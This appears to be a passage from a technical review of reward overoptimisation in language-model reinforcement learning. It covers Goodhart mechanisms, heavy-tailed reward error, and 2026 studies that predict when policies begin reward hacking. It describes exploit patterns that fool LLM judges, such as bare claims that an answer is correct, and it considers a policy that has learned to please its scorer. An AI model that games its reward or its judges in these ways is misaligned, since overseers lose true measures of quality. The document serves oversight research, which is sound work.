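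E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The formula is exact if both X and Z follow a normal distribution, and approximately right if X is normal and the noise stays within a narrow range. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, the ratio at the end of the formula is 0.8, so each extra point of proxy reward brings 0.8 points of true reward. The proxy then overstates the gain by a constant proportion, but true reward never falls, however hard the developer optimises. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, and concluded that either the noise in their proxies broke these assumptions or another mechanism was responsible.

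Noise breaks the assumptions if extreme errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies how the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. Suppose half of all outputs are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. Each output's proxy reward is its true reward plus an independent error, and the developer keeps only outputs whose proxy reward reaches some threshold. The table gives the share of kept outputs that are good under three error distributions: normal with a standard deviation of 1, exponential with a mean of 1, and a power law in which an error exceeds x with probability 1/x² (for x ≥ 1).

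| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 80% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 61% |
| 11 | 100% | 73% | 55% |

At a threshold of 2, all three proxies have improved the outputs, and the power-law proxy has done better than the exponential one. To pass any threshold, a bad output needs an error one point larger than a good output does. With normal error, that extra point is very unlikely at high thresholds. With exponential error, it is equally unlikely at every threshold, so quality levels off. With power-law error, it hardly matters once the threshold is high, and the kept outputs become as mixed as they were at the start, because an error large enough to lift a bad output over 10 will quite often lift it over 11 too.

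A high correlation between proxy and goal offers little protection against thick-tailed error. As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a developer should keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of outputs, where ρ is the correlation over all outputs. With a correlation of 0.99, the developer could keep as few as the top 14%, which is about as selective as taking the best of seven. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

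### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, apply this reasoning to training with a KL penalty. They call a quantity heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. They prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time, but with a small probability c/t it produces an output whose proxy reward exceeds t. This adds at least about c to the average proxy reward. As t grows, the policy produces these outputs less often, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. If the true reward is not also heavy-tailed, it ends up no higher than at the start. Developers add the KL penalty to guard against errors in the reward model, but it would barely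 penalize such a policy.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that true reward grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty, if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true reward has no upper limit.

They then tested two open reward models for heavy tails, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the best one they found just 1% of the time would take about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average proxy reward by only about 0.02. They found no sign of the errors that their first theorem requires, though their search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences and could have missed some.

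Light-tailed, independent error should not lead to overoptimisation, yet Gao and colleagues found plenty of it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error is not independent of true reward, since the outputs that a reward model overrates most tend to be bad in other ways. They allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones. Error that depends on true reward can cause overoptimisation even if it averages zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, such error affects only middling outputs, so strong selection favours overrated middling outputs over excellent ones.

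### When the relation changes at the extremes

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the policy out of the range where proxy and goal were correlated. Suppose that longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and at first the policy improves by writing more. Eventually its answers are longer than any in the data, and extra length stops helping or starts to hurt, but the reward model still scores it highly. We would therefore expect proxy and goal to agree early on, when the policy still writes answers of lengths that the training data covers.

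They also use this to interpret the coefficients in their fitted curves, attributing the gap between the initial slopes of proxy and gold reward to regressional Goodhart and β mostly to extremal Goodhart. On this interpretation, β shrinks as reward models get larger because larger models remain accurate over a wider range of outputs.

Causal Goodhart can also involve length. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to use length as a sign of quality. A policy that makes its answers longer without adding information then earns more proxy reward without improving them. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that deliberately manipulates the proxy, and they considered their models too weak for that.

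### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy can also be accurate about everything it measures and still omit something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world where resources are limited and the proxy covers only some of several valuable attributes. In its main example, the designers of a recommendation system care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality, which is costly to measure. It omits diversity, which is also costly, and well-being, which is extremely hard to measure.

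Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, giving a utility of 16. Giving up a very small amount of diversity frees enough resources to increase revenue by about seven times that amount, so optimising the proxy initially raises utility quickly. This ratio falls as revenue grows. Utility peaks at 20, when all four attributes are at 5. If optimisation continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and utility is 14.1, lower than at the start.

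Utility rises at first here because the system started high on the attributes the proxy ignored and low on the ones it measured. If all four attributes had started at 5, the same proxy would have lowered utility from the outset.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that improvement near the starting point is certain under three conditions. The proxy must include the attributes that currently yield the most utility for the resources they use. It must assign them the same value as the designers do, with everything else held at its current level. The system must also be efficient, reducing the omitted attributes only when this raises the proxy. Without the last condition, even the first step could do harm, and a designer guarding against the worst case would have to switch the system off immediately.

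They also prove that continued optimisation eventually pushes utility below any given level. The proof assumes that the proxy never changes, that the system optimises it completely, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. It also assumes that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Real systems rarely optimise anything completely, so the theorem, which describes where a fixed proxy leads in the limit, is of little use for predicting any particular training run.

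### Limited capability as a safeguard

Even a small flaw in a proxy can make the policy that scores best under it fail at the intended objective. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at one state on the way to the goal, where it gives a twentieth of the goal's reward. An agent that reaches the goal must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The policy with the highest average proxy reward therefore stays at the intermediate state and never pursues the goal.

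An agent has to be capable enough to find and carry out such a policy before it can do this kind of damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) builds a general theory on this point. A policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. A highly capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward is far more dangerous, because it will rearrange the world to suit a goal unrelated to what people want. The paper calls an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the values of these two cases.

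They prove that a fully capable agent avoids catastrophe only if the proxy contains a very large amount of information about the true reward. The designer has to identify a safe outcome and enough alternatives in case that one is unattainable. They suggest that for a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need to describe millions or billions of them.

With weaker optimisation, a proxy can be useful even if it contains very little information. Marklund and colleagues limit the agent's capability with a KL penalty that keeps it near the uninformed policies. They prove that for any information budget above zero, there is some proxy within that budget and some level of optimisation that together do better than any uninformed policy. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The only other condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how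 well they turn out, so that choosing between them can matter. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists, but a developer cannot use it to find out whether a given proxy helps at first or how far to optimise it.

The catastrophe result rests on stronger assumptions. The objective must depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about, and the designer must fix it in advance. The agent must know its environment and optimise fully. In the basic version, the agent also cannot infer the value of one outcome from the value of any other. Reward models work very differently, because they learn by generalising from some outputs to others. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes with the same value, and argue that the information required would still be prohibitive, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

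## What determines when they part?

The explanations above cover why the proxy and the true reward eventually diverge, but not when in a run this happens. Several experiments from 2026 link the timing to when the policy discovers an exploit. Training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has produced it in a rollout and the scorer has rewarded it. Until that has happened often enough, a badly flawed scorer gives almost the same rewards as a sound one, and the overseer sees both objectives rise.

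### How a rare behaviour spreads

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with the Price equation, which biologists use to work out how natural selection changes the average value of a trait from one generation to the next. Here the population is the policy's outputs. Let s be 1 for an output that shows some trait and 0 for any other, and let p be the share of outputs with the trait. One training update changes this share by

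Δp = Cov(ω, s)

where ω is an output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is over the outputs of the policy before the update.

A simplified update shows what this implies for an exploit. Suppose training multiplies each output's probability by 1 + η(r − r̄), where r is the output's proxy reward, r̄ is the average proxy reward and η is a small step size. Then

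Δp = η p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ is the average proxy reward of outputs that contain the exploit and r₀ is the average for the rest. While the exploit is rare, its growth depends on how often the policy produces it and on how much more it earns than other outputs. If either quantity is zero, the exploit does not spread. Each increase in p also makes the next increase larger, so an exploit can stay almost invisible for a long time and then take over within a few dozen steps. Real updates also carry over from one output to similar ones, so the formula is only a rough guide.

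The probability p that a language model produces a given exploit is never exactly zero. But an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 outputs would appear only about once every 390 steps in a run with 256 rollouts per step, and many runs are shorter than that.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a model with 0.5 billion parameters that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right. After 100 updates, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. Hints had almost no effect on models whose training hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time. With four options, copying a hint that is right 25% of the time earns no more reward than guessing.

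The scorer in this experiment had no flaw. A policy that copies hints that are right 90% of the time will score 90% in training, and an overseer needs prompts with wrong hints to find out what the policy has learned. The Price equation closely matched the measured changes, but Soubki and colleagues point out that it accounts for changes between checkpoints and does not forecast them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

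### Rare exploits are slow to take off

To see how an exploit's starting frequency affects when the proxy and the objective part, the company Prime Intellect planted an arbitrary exploit in a small training run (*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints*, 2026). A model with 1 billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden bonus whenever a story contained a particular word, which the prompt never mentioned.

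| Bonus word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half of stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% of stories when the run ended at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that an exploit's rarity delays its discovery in training but never prevents it. The evidence for the rarest words is weak. All the starting frequencies are multiples of 1 in 640, so the starting frequency for "Tuesday" may come from a single story. The conclusion also applies only to exploits that the policy produces at least occasionally during the run.

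Models do not always find the exploits available in training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit built in, where reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers had expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they trained tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to the next. An overseer of those runs would have seen little sign of the scorer's loopholes.

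### Exposure

The growth formula suggests that an overseer could estimate the risk from each loophole before training by measuring how often the policy produces the exploit and how often the scorer accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems. The only reward was the verdict of a language-model judge, which compared the policy's answer with a reference answer.

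Judges of this kind can be accurate on ordinary answers and still accept nonsense. The six judges whose accuracy the researchers measured scored between 93% and 99% on the policy's own answers, after giving right and wrong answers equal weight. Yet some of them often accepted a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer was correct. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 such patterns. For each pattern they measured two quantities before training:

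- Propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that consist mainly of the pattern.
- The false-positive rate is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer.

Exposure is the product of the two. Multiplying it by the 256 responses in each training step gives the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per step due to the pattern at the start of training. All exposure figures below are these per-step numbers.

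The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have wrongly rewarded fewer than 0.03 responses per step. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on a mixture of its own correct answers and examples of the 14 patterns, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the mixture. They rotated these shares across three starting policies so that every pattern appeared at every share.

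They then trained for 300 steps in each of 36 main runs, with seven judges. Three of these were controls with no patterns in the fine-tuning data. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice. They defined onset as the first test at which a pattern's share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points, if the next test confirmed the rise.

In all 12 runs that reached onset, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only six, and the pattern with the highest propensity in only two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 reached onset in the main runs, and none of the controls reached onset.

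A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can be a poor guide to whether policies trained against it will exploit it. In a comparison of two judges, one was a fine-tuned version of the other and was more accurate on the policy's answers (98% against 93%). On hard problems, policies trained against the fine-tuned judge exploited it in all three runs, while policies trained against the original did so in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, and the original did so on 13%.

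Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs, each with a rule blocking one pattern. Beforehand, they used exposure to predict which pattern the policy would exploit next, and they were right in three of the four runs. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern originally exploited first, onset came only 10 and 20 steps later. A developer who patches one loophole may therefore gain little time if another has nearly as much exposure.

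### Estimating an onset

Across the 12 first onsets, the step of onset t was roughly proportional to one over the exposure x. The fitted line was

log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x

which is the same as t = 281/x^1.03. Since the exponent is so close to 1, onset comes at about the step where the policy would have earned 280 wrong rewards if it had kept earning them at its starting rate. The actual number was between 234 and 804, because the rate rises as training reinforces the pattern.

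Lyu and colleagues used this line to make predictions for six new runs. In each run, they put only two patterns into the fine-tuning data, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of it. In the first run, one pattern was the sentence "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." The other was a claim that the answer was correct and could be proved from some theorems.

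| Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Advanced algorithms" | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| "Theorems" | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |

The judge was more easily fooled by the second pattern, but the policy produced the first almost four times as often. The estimate then goes as follows:

1. The exposure of the first pattern is 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33.
2. The natural logarithm of 3.33 is 1.20, so log t = 5.64 − 1.03 × 1.20 = 4.40.
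3. Onset should come at about step 82, with a 90% range from step 44 to step 153.

The policy exploited the first pattern, with onset at step 60. At the start of training, about 1.3% of responses (3.33 out of 256) had earned wrong rewards through the exploit. An overseer comparing the judge's scores with correct grades would have needed a large sample to notice so small a gap.

Exposure correctly predicted the pattern in all six new runs, and every onset fell within its predicted range. But the ranges are wide, with the last step about three and a half times the first. All six onsets came before the central estimate, at 62% to 73% of that step, so an overseer who planned the first careful check for the estimated step would have been too late in all six runs.

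The one-over-exposure pattern may not hold in other settings. In the forest stories, the bonus word always earned its reward, so exposure depended only on how often the word appeared. "Midnight" was five times as common at the start as "copper", and "forgotten" was five times as common as "midnight". Given copper's 45 steps, the pattern would give 9 steps for "midnight" and about 2 for "forgotten", but they took 18 and 11. These results are closer to the growth formula, in which each doubling of the starting frequency saves a fixed number of steps. However, Lyu and colleagues also tested a measure based on that kind of growth, and it tracked onset somewhat less closely than exposure did.

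Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six new runs, the second pattern later replaced the first, even though its exposure before training was below 1.5. Once nearly every response contains an exploit, the average reward is high, and training favours whichever exploit the judge accepts most often, as long as the policy still produces it.

### Easy and hard problems

All 12 onsets occurred in runs on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None of the 12 runs on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, reached onset, even though some patterns in those runs had an exposure as high as 9.4. That is nearly five times the lowest exposure that led to onset on hard problems.

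The explanation lies in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the training algorithm in these runs. The policy writes eight answers to each problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. An exploit therefore gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q of all answers and a share f of those with the exploit, the exploit's average advantage is about

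(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

An exploit that the judge accepts half the time spreads on hard problems and dies out on easy ones. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems, which gives the exploit an advantage of (0.5 − 0.2)/0.4 = 0.75. They accepted about 64% of answers to easy problems, which gives it an advantage of (0.5 − 0.64)/0.48 = −0.29. This dependence on how often the judge accepts other answers also explains the one wrong prediction in the runs with a blocked pattern. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the starting policy's answers 26% of the time, so the pattern had almost no advantage.

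Prime Intellect found what looks like the opposite in a second set of runs, where the model followed writing instructions and earned a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". When the instructions were so easy that the model followed them perfectly from the start, the word appeared in half of the outputs after 47 to 51 steps. Reaching that point took 58 to 77 steps with moderately hard instructions, on which the model could improve gradually, and 38 steps with instructions that were nearly impossible to satisfy in full.

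The difference in rewards explains the two findings. In the mathematics runs, an exploit took the place of a real answer and could earn no more than a correct one, so it offered no advantage when most answers were already correct. The bonus for "silver" came on top of the reward for following instructions. When every output follows the instructions perfectly, the bonus is the only difference in reward between outputs, so it is all that training can act on. Whether easy tasks protect against an exploit therefore depends on whether the exploit replaces good work or adds to the reward for it.

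### Shortcuts that accompany real success

An exploit that adds to the reward can also spread more quickly if it already tends to appear in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL to study this kind of exploit. They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following written instructions and answering health questions. Two judges scored each answer. The clean judge scored it against a rubric, and the biased judge looked only for one chosen feature. The proxy reward was

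r̃ = clean score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the biased judge found the feature and 0 otherwise. Because the researchers recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the policy began to chase the bonus. The clean judge is only a stand-in for the intended objective, but in a check on 24 training steps its scores differed from human ones by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They tried four features on each task: particular words, a warm or polite closing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed layout. Onset required the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers containing the feature to pass their respective thresholds at the same time. Since any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and used the onset step that came up most often.

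Six of the eight runs reached onset, at steps ranging from 68 to 478. After onset, proxy reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. In the other two runs, where the bonus was for a polite closing in instruction following and a fixed layout in health answers, the policy never exploited it. The researchers think both features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover them in the time available. An overseer who relied on those two runs would have approved a scorer with a deliberately planted flaw.

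To explain the differences in timing, Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps, before any run had reached onset. They counted an answer as a success if its clean score was above 0.5, and computed an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (odds that a successful answer has the feature) / (odds that an unsuccessful answer has it)

The odds are the share of answers with the feature divided by the share without it. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in successful and unsuccessful answers, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in unsuccessful ones. For example, if 10% of unsuccessful answers praise themselves, a ratio of 0.53 means about 5.6% of successful answers do.

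| Task | Feature | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Polite closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Features with higher odds ratios generally led to earlier onsets. A plausible reason, based on the growth formula, is that a feature's reward advantage is the 0.5 bonus plus or minus any difference in clean score between answers with and without it. That difference cancels part of the bonus if the feature tends to come with worse answers, but if it comes with better answers, training on the clean score alone would already make it more common.

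In one respect, closer early agreement predicted earlier failure, which is awkward for an overseer who relies on early agreement. The policy first exploited the features that had correlated with real success in the first 60 steps, or at least had not correlated with failure. Self-praise would have looked suspicious from the start because it was concentrated in bad answers, yet it took over 450 steps to become a problem.

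The evidence for this comes from six runs. If odds ratio and onset were unrelated, a rank correlation this strong (−0.83) would occur about 6% of the time. Only two of the ratios are above 1, and both are barely above it. Both of the late onsets involve self-praise, so something about self-praise other than its odds ratio might explain them. The odds ratio also doesn't account for how common each feature was to begin with, which mattered a great deal in the exposure study.

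The pattern is less stable than Wang and colleagues suggest. They reran two of the settings, particular words in health answers and the fixed layout in instruction following, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 instead of 0.5. They report that the relationship held throughout, but with a bonus of 0.3, the fixed layout had the higher odds ratio (0.88 against 0.79) and a much later onset (step 316 against step 133). The same reversal occurs with a bonus of 1.0, and with the original bonus if the ratio covers only the first 30 steps. The large gap between self-praise and the other features may be real, but the odds ratio does not reliably predict the order of onset among the rest.

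The size of the bonus had a clearer effect. For particular words in health answers, raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 brought onset forward from step 133 to step 70. The bonus made little difference to how fast the fixed layout spread after onset. The layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers whatever the bonus, whereas particular words in health answers went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps with the original bonus. When asked for the fixed layout, the untrained model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features. A policy may be slow to exploit a flaw because the exploit is hard to carry out. Wang and colleagues also built a detector for spotting onset in training logs, which belongs with the warning signs discussed later.

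### The same loophole under different recipes

The exposure study and CHERRL changed the loophole or the judge and kept most other training settings fixed. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) instead kept the loopholes fixed and varied the training recipe, including the model's size, the order of the problems, the number of rollouts per problem and the learning rate. It used two loopholes. The first, described earlier, lets a coding model replace the function that tests its solution, and the second rewards programs for passing only the examples shown in the problem. The study comprised 325 runs under 33 recipes, using Qwen models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. It defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks.

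The hacking rate before training did not determine when onset came. One policy that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach onset than another that hacked less. Identical starting policies reached onset at very different times when trained with different recipes. Onset time varied widely even between runs of the same recipe that differed only in random seed.

Deng and colleagues therefore set out to predict a range of onsets for each recipe. Their simulator, SimHack, leaves out the model's parameters and tracks only three probabilities for each problem: that a rollout solves it, hacks it or does neither. A simulated run has four stages:

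1. Sample the untrained policy on every problem to estimate the three starting probabilities.
2. Draw imaginary rollouts for the problems that the recipe schedules next.
3. Adjust the probabilities for all problems according to which rollouts earned reward. A rewarded hack on one problem can make hacks on others more likely.
4. Repeat from the second stage until the run ends.

The size of each adjustment comes from real training runs. In the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model under one recipe, used it to predict onset for the 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes, and compared the predictions with real runs. As a benchmark, they used five real runs to predict onset in five others with the same recipe.

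| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation with actual onsets across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss when predicting early onsets | 7.9% | 8.3% |

The simulator did better than real runs because it can produce 100 simulated runs per recipe, which average out much of the random variation between runs. In the benchmark, two groups of five real runs with identical settings had median onsets that differed by almost a quarter on average. So an overseer who has watched one run show no problem until step 200 has learned rather little about when the next run of the same recipe will go wrong.

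These averages also make both methods look slightly more accurate than they are. Both had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, probably because most of its runs never reached onset and the researchers counted such runs as reaching it at the last step. Without that recipe, the errors are about 13% and 27%. The last row of the table matters most for safety because it concerns the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset. On that measure, the simulator had almost no advantage, and it did worse than the real runs on three of the eight recipes.

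The order of the problems strongly affected onset. The researchers used the simulator to choose four promising orderings, and in real training these delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orderings. Onset tended to come earlier when easy problems went first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering leaves the hard problems together at the end, when few correct solutions remain to compete with hacks. That fits the finding that exploits spread on hard problems and not on easy ones. Onset also came earlier with more rollouts per problem, since a larger sample is more likely to include a rare hack.

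### Why exposure and the initial hacking rate disagree

Exposure, which depends heavily on how often the starting policy produces an exploit, predicted the first exploit and roughly when it appeared. The initial hacking rate seems to measure much the same thing, but it did not determine when hacking began in the SimHack runs, which held different things constant from the exposure study.

Lyu and colleagues mostly compared patterns competing within a single run. Patterns in the same run share a learning rate, a set of problems and a number of rollouts, so these cannot affect which pattern comes first. Their timing formula comes from runs with one set of training settings, all on hard problems. Deng and colleagues compared runs in which those settings differed. In the growth formula, a higher learning rate raises η and easier problems raise r₀, and either can outweigh a difference in p.

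The timing formula was far off in the coding experiment described earlier, which used a different recipe. The hacking rate before training was 0.09%, which means an exposure of at most 0.23. For that exposure, the formula predicts onset at about step 1,300, but every run reached onset within about 100 steps. Exposure is therefore better suited to ranking the known loopholes in a planned run than to estimating how many steps are safe. To predict timing, an overseer would need reference runs from a similar set-up, as SimHack does.

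Both methods also require knowing in advance what an exploit looks like. Lyu and colleagues searched for 14 known patterns and had to teach them to the policy, because it almost never produced them unprompted. CHERRL's bonuses and SimHack's loopholes were also built in deliberately. Natural exploits may be too rare at the start of training for an overseer to measure well. EleutherAI tried to estimate such rates by steering a model towards exploits and then correcting for the steering, but early in training the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

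The policies in the exposure study, CHERRL and SimHack had 4 billion parameters or fewer. A larger model may produce exploits that a small one never would, and these may appear suddenly as size increases, so a list of loopholes based on small models could omit the ones a larger model would exploit.

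## How strong is early agreement as evidence that the proxy is safe?

How far early agreement should reassure an overseer depends on how much likelier it is with a sound proxy than with a flawed one. At least three explanations fit a run in which proxy reward and quality are rising together:

- The proxy is sound, and raising it will go on improving the outputs for as long as training lasts.
- The proxy has a latent flaw. It gives high scores to some bad outputs, but the policy doesn't yet produce them often enough for training to reinforce them.
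- The policy has learned to please whatever scores it, and for now the scorer rewards what the developers want.

Early agreement is likely in all three cases. A sound proxy agrees with the intended objective by definition. A proxy with a latent flaw still agrees almost entirely, because it wrongly scores only a tiny share of the policy's outputs. A policy that has learned to do whatever scores well behaves well wherever the scorer and the developers agree, which may be nearly everywhere early in training.

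### Working out the probability

Suppose that before training the overseer puts the probability of a harmful flaw at 20%, where "harmful" means that the planned amount of training would leave the outputs worse. Suppose also that early agreement appears in 90% of runs with such a flaw and in 95% of runs without one, since noise and unrelated bugs spoil a few runs of either kind. Out of 1,000 runs, 200 have the flaw and 180 of those show early agreement. Of the 800 without it, 760 do. The overseer is looking at one of these 940 promising runs, and Bayes' theorem gives

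P(flaw | agreement) = 180 / (180 + 760) ≈ 19.1%

Early agreement has lowered the probability of a harmful flaw by less than one percentage point. The probability of seeing early agreement is 0.90 if the proxy has a harmful flaw and 0.95 if it does not, so observing it multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. These inputs are illustrative, so it helps to vary them.

| Probability of a harmful flaw before training | Chance of early agreement with the flaw | Chance of early agreement without it | Probability of the flaw after early agreement |
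|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 95% | 19.1% |
| 5% | 90% | 95% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% | 48.6% |
| 20% | 99% | 95% | 20.7% |
| 20% | 50% | 95% | 11.6% |
| 20% | 20% | 95% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 5% | 95% | 1.3% |

Early agreement would lower the probability from 20% to 5% only if four out of five harmful flaws showed up early. The experiments described so far don't suggest that so many do. With learned reward models, gold reward nearly always rose before it fell, and none of the planted bonuses in CHERRL took hold before step 68.

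Repeating the check adds little. Ten independent checks with the same likelihoods would lower the probability to about 13%, but checks on a single run are far from independent. If the policy has not found an exploit by step 20, it probably won't have found one by step 21, whether or not one exists. Greater precision doesn't help much either. Ten thousand human comparisons at an early checkpoint could leave no doubt that quality has risen, but we would expect it to rise under all three explanations.

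A failed check is more informative than a passed one. Of the 60 runs without early agreement, 20 have the flaw, so failing the check raises the probability of the flaw from 20% to 33%.

### What early agreement rules out

Early agreement is strong evidence against faults that would show up at once. Examples are a reversed sign that makes training reward the worse output of each pair, a proxy that has no relation to quality, and a policy that already produces an exploit in a large share of its outputs.

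Suppose the overseer starts with a 5% probability that the proxy opposes the goal from the outset, 20% that it has a latent flaw and 75% that it is sound. Suppose also that an opposed proxy would show early agreement only 2% of the time, through bad measurement, while the other two always would. Seeing agreement then cuts the probability of an opposed proxy from 5% to about 0.1%. The probability of a latent flaw rises slightly, to about 21%, because the other two possibilities share the lost probability in proportion to their size. Early agreement is therefore strong evidence against an opposed proxy, but not against a latent flaw, which is the fault that causes overoptimisation.

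### Nine flawed proxies

An overseer's initial estimate of the probability that a flawed proxy will turn harmful should depend partly on how often such proxies do. For an early systematic study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments and trained policies of different sizes against them. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment. Because the environments were simulated, the researchers could compute the true reward as well as the proxy.

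| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as models grew? | Was there a sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic policy | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
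| Pandemic policy | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (an Atari game) | Penalises jerky movement too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose control | Uses health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell under five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly at some model size. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions. In one of them, a policy controlled a few self-driving cars joining a busy highway. Small models let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger models stopped the cars on the ramp. Average speed went up because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but average commute time got worse because the stopped cars never arrived.

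A developer who tried that proxy on a small model would have seen a sensible policy and no sign of the one a larger model would learn. Early agreement on a small model is therefore weak evidence about a large one. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect with their two sizes of language model, possibly because the traffic simulator's hand-written formula has sharper loopholes than the learned scores they used.

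Pan and colleagues designed every proxy to be flawed, so five out of nine is not a base rate for real systems. The count also depends on whether model size or training time varies. "Harmless" in the table means harmless over the range of model sizes they tried. The Riverraid proxy that under-penalised jerky movement did no harm as models grew, but when they trained a policy on it for longer in a separate experiment, true reward at first rose with the proxy and then declined.

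### Correlation in the first 1% of training

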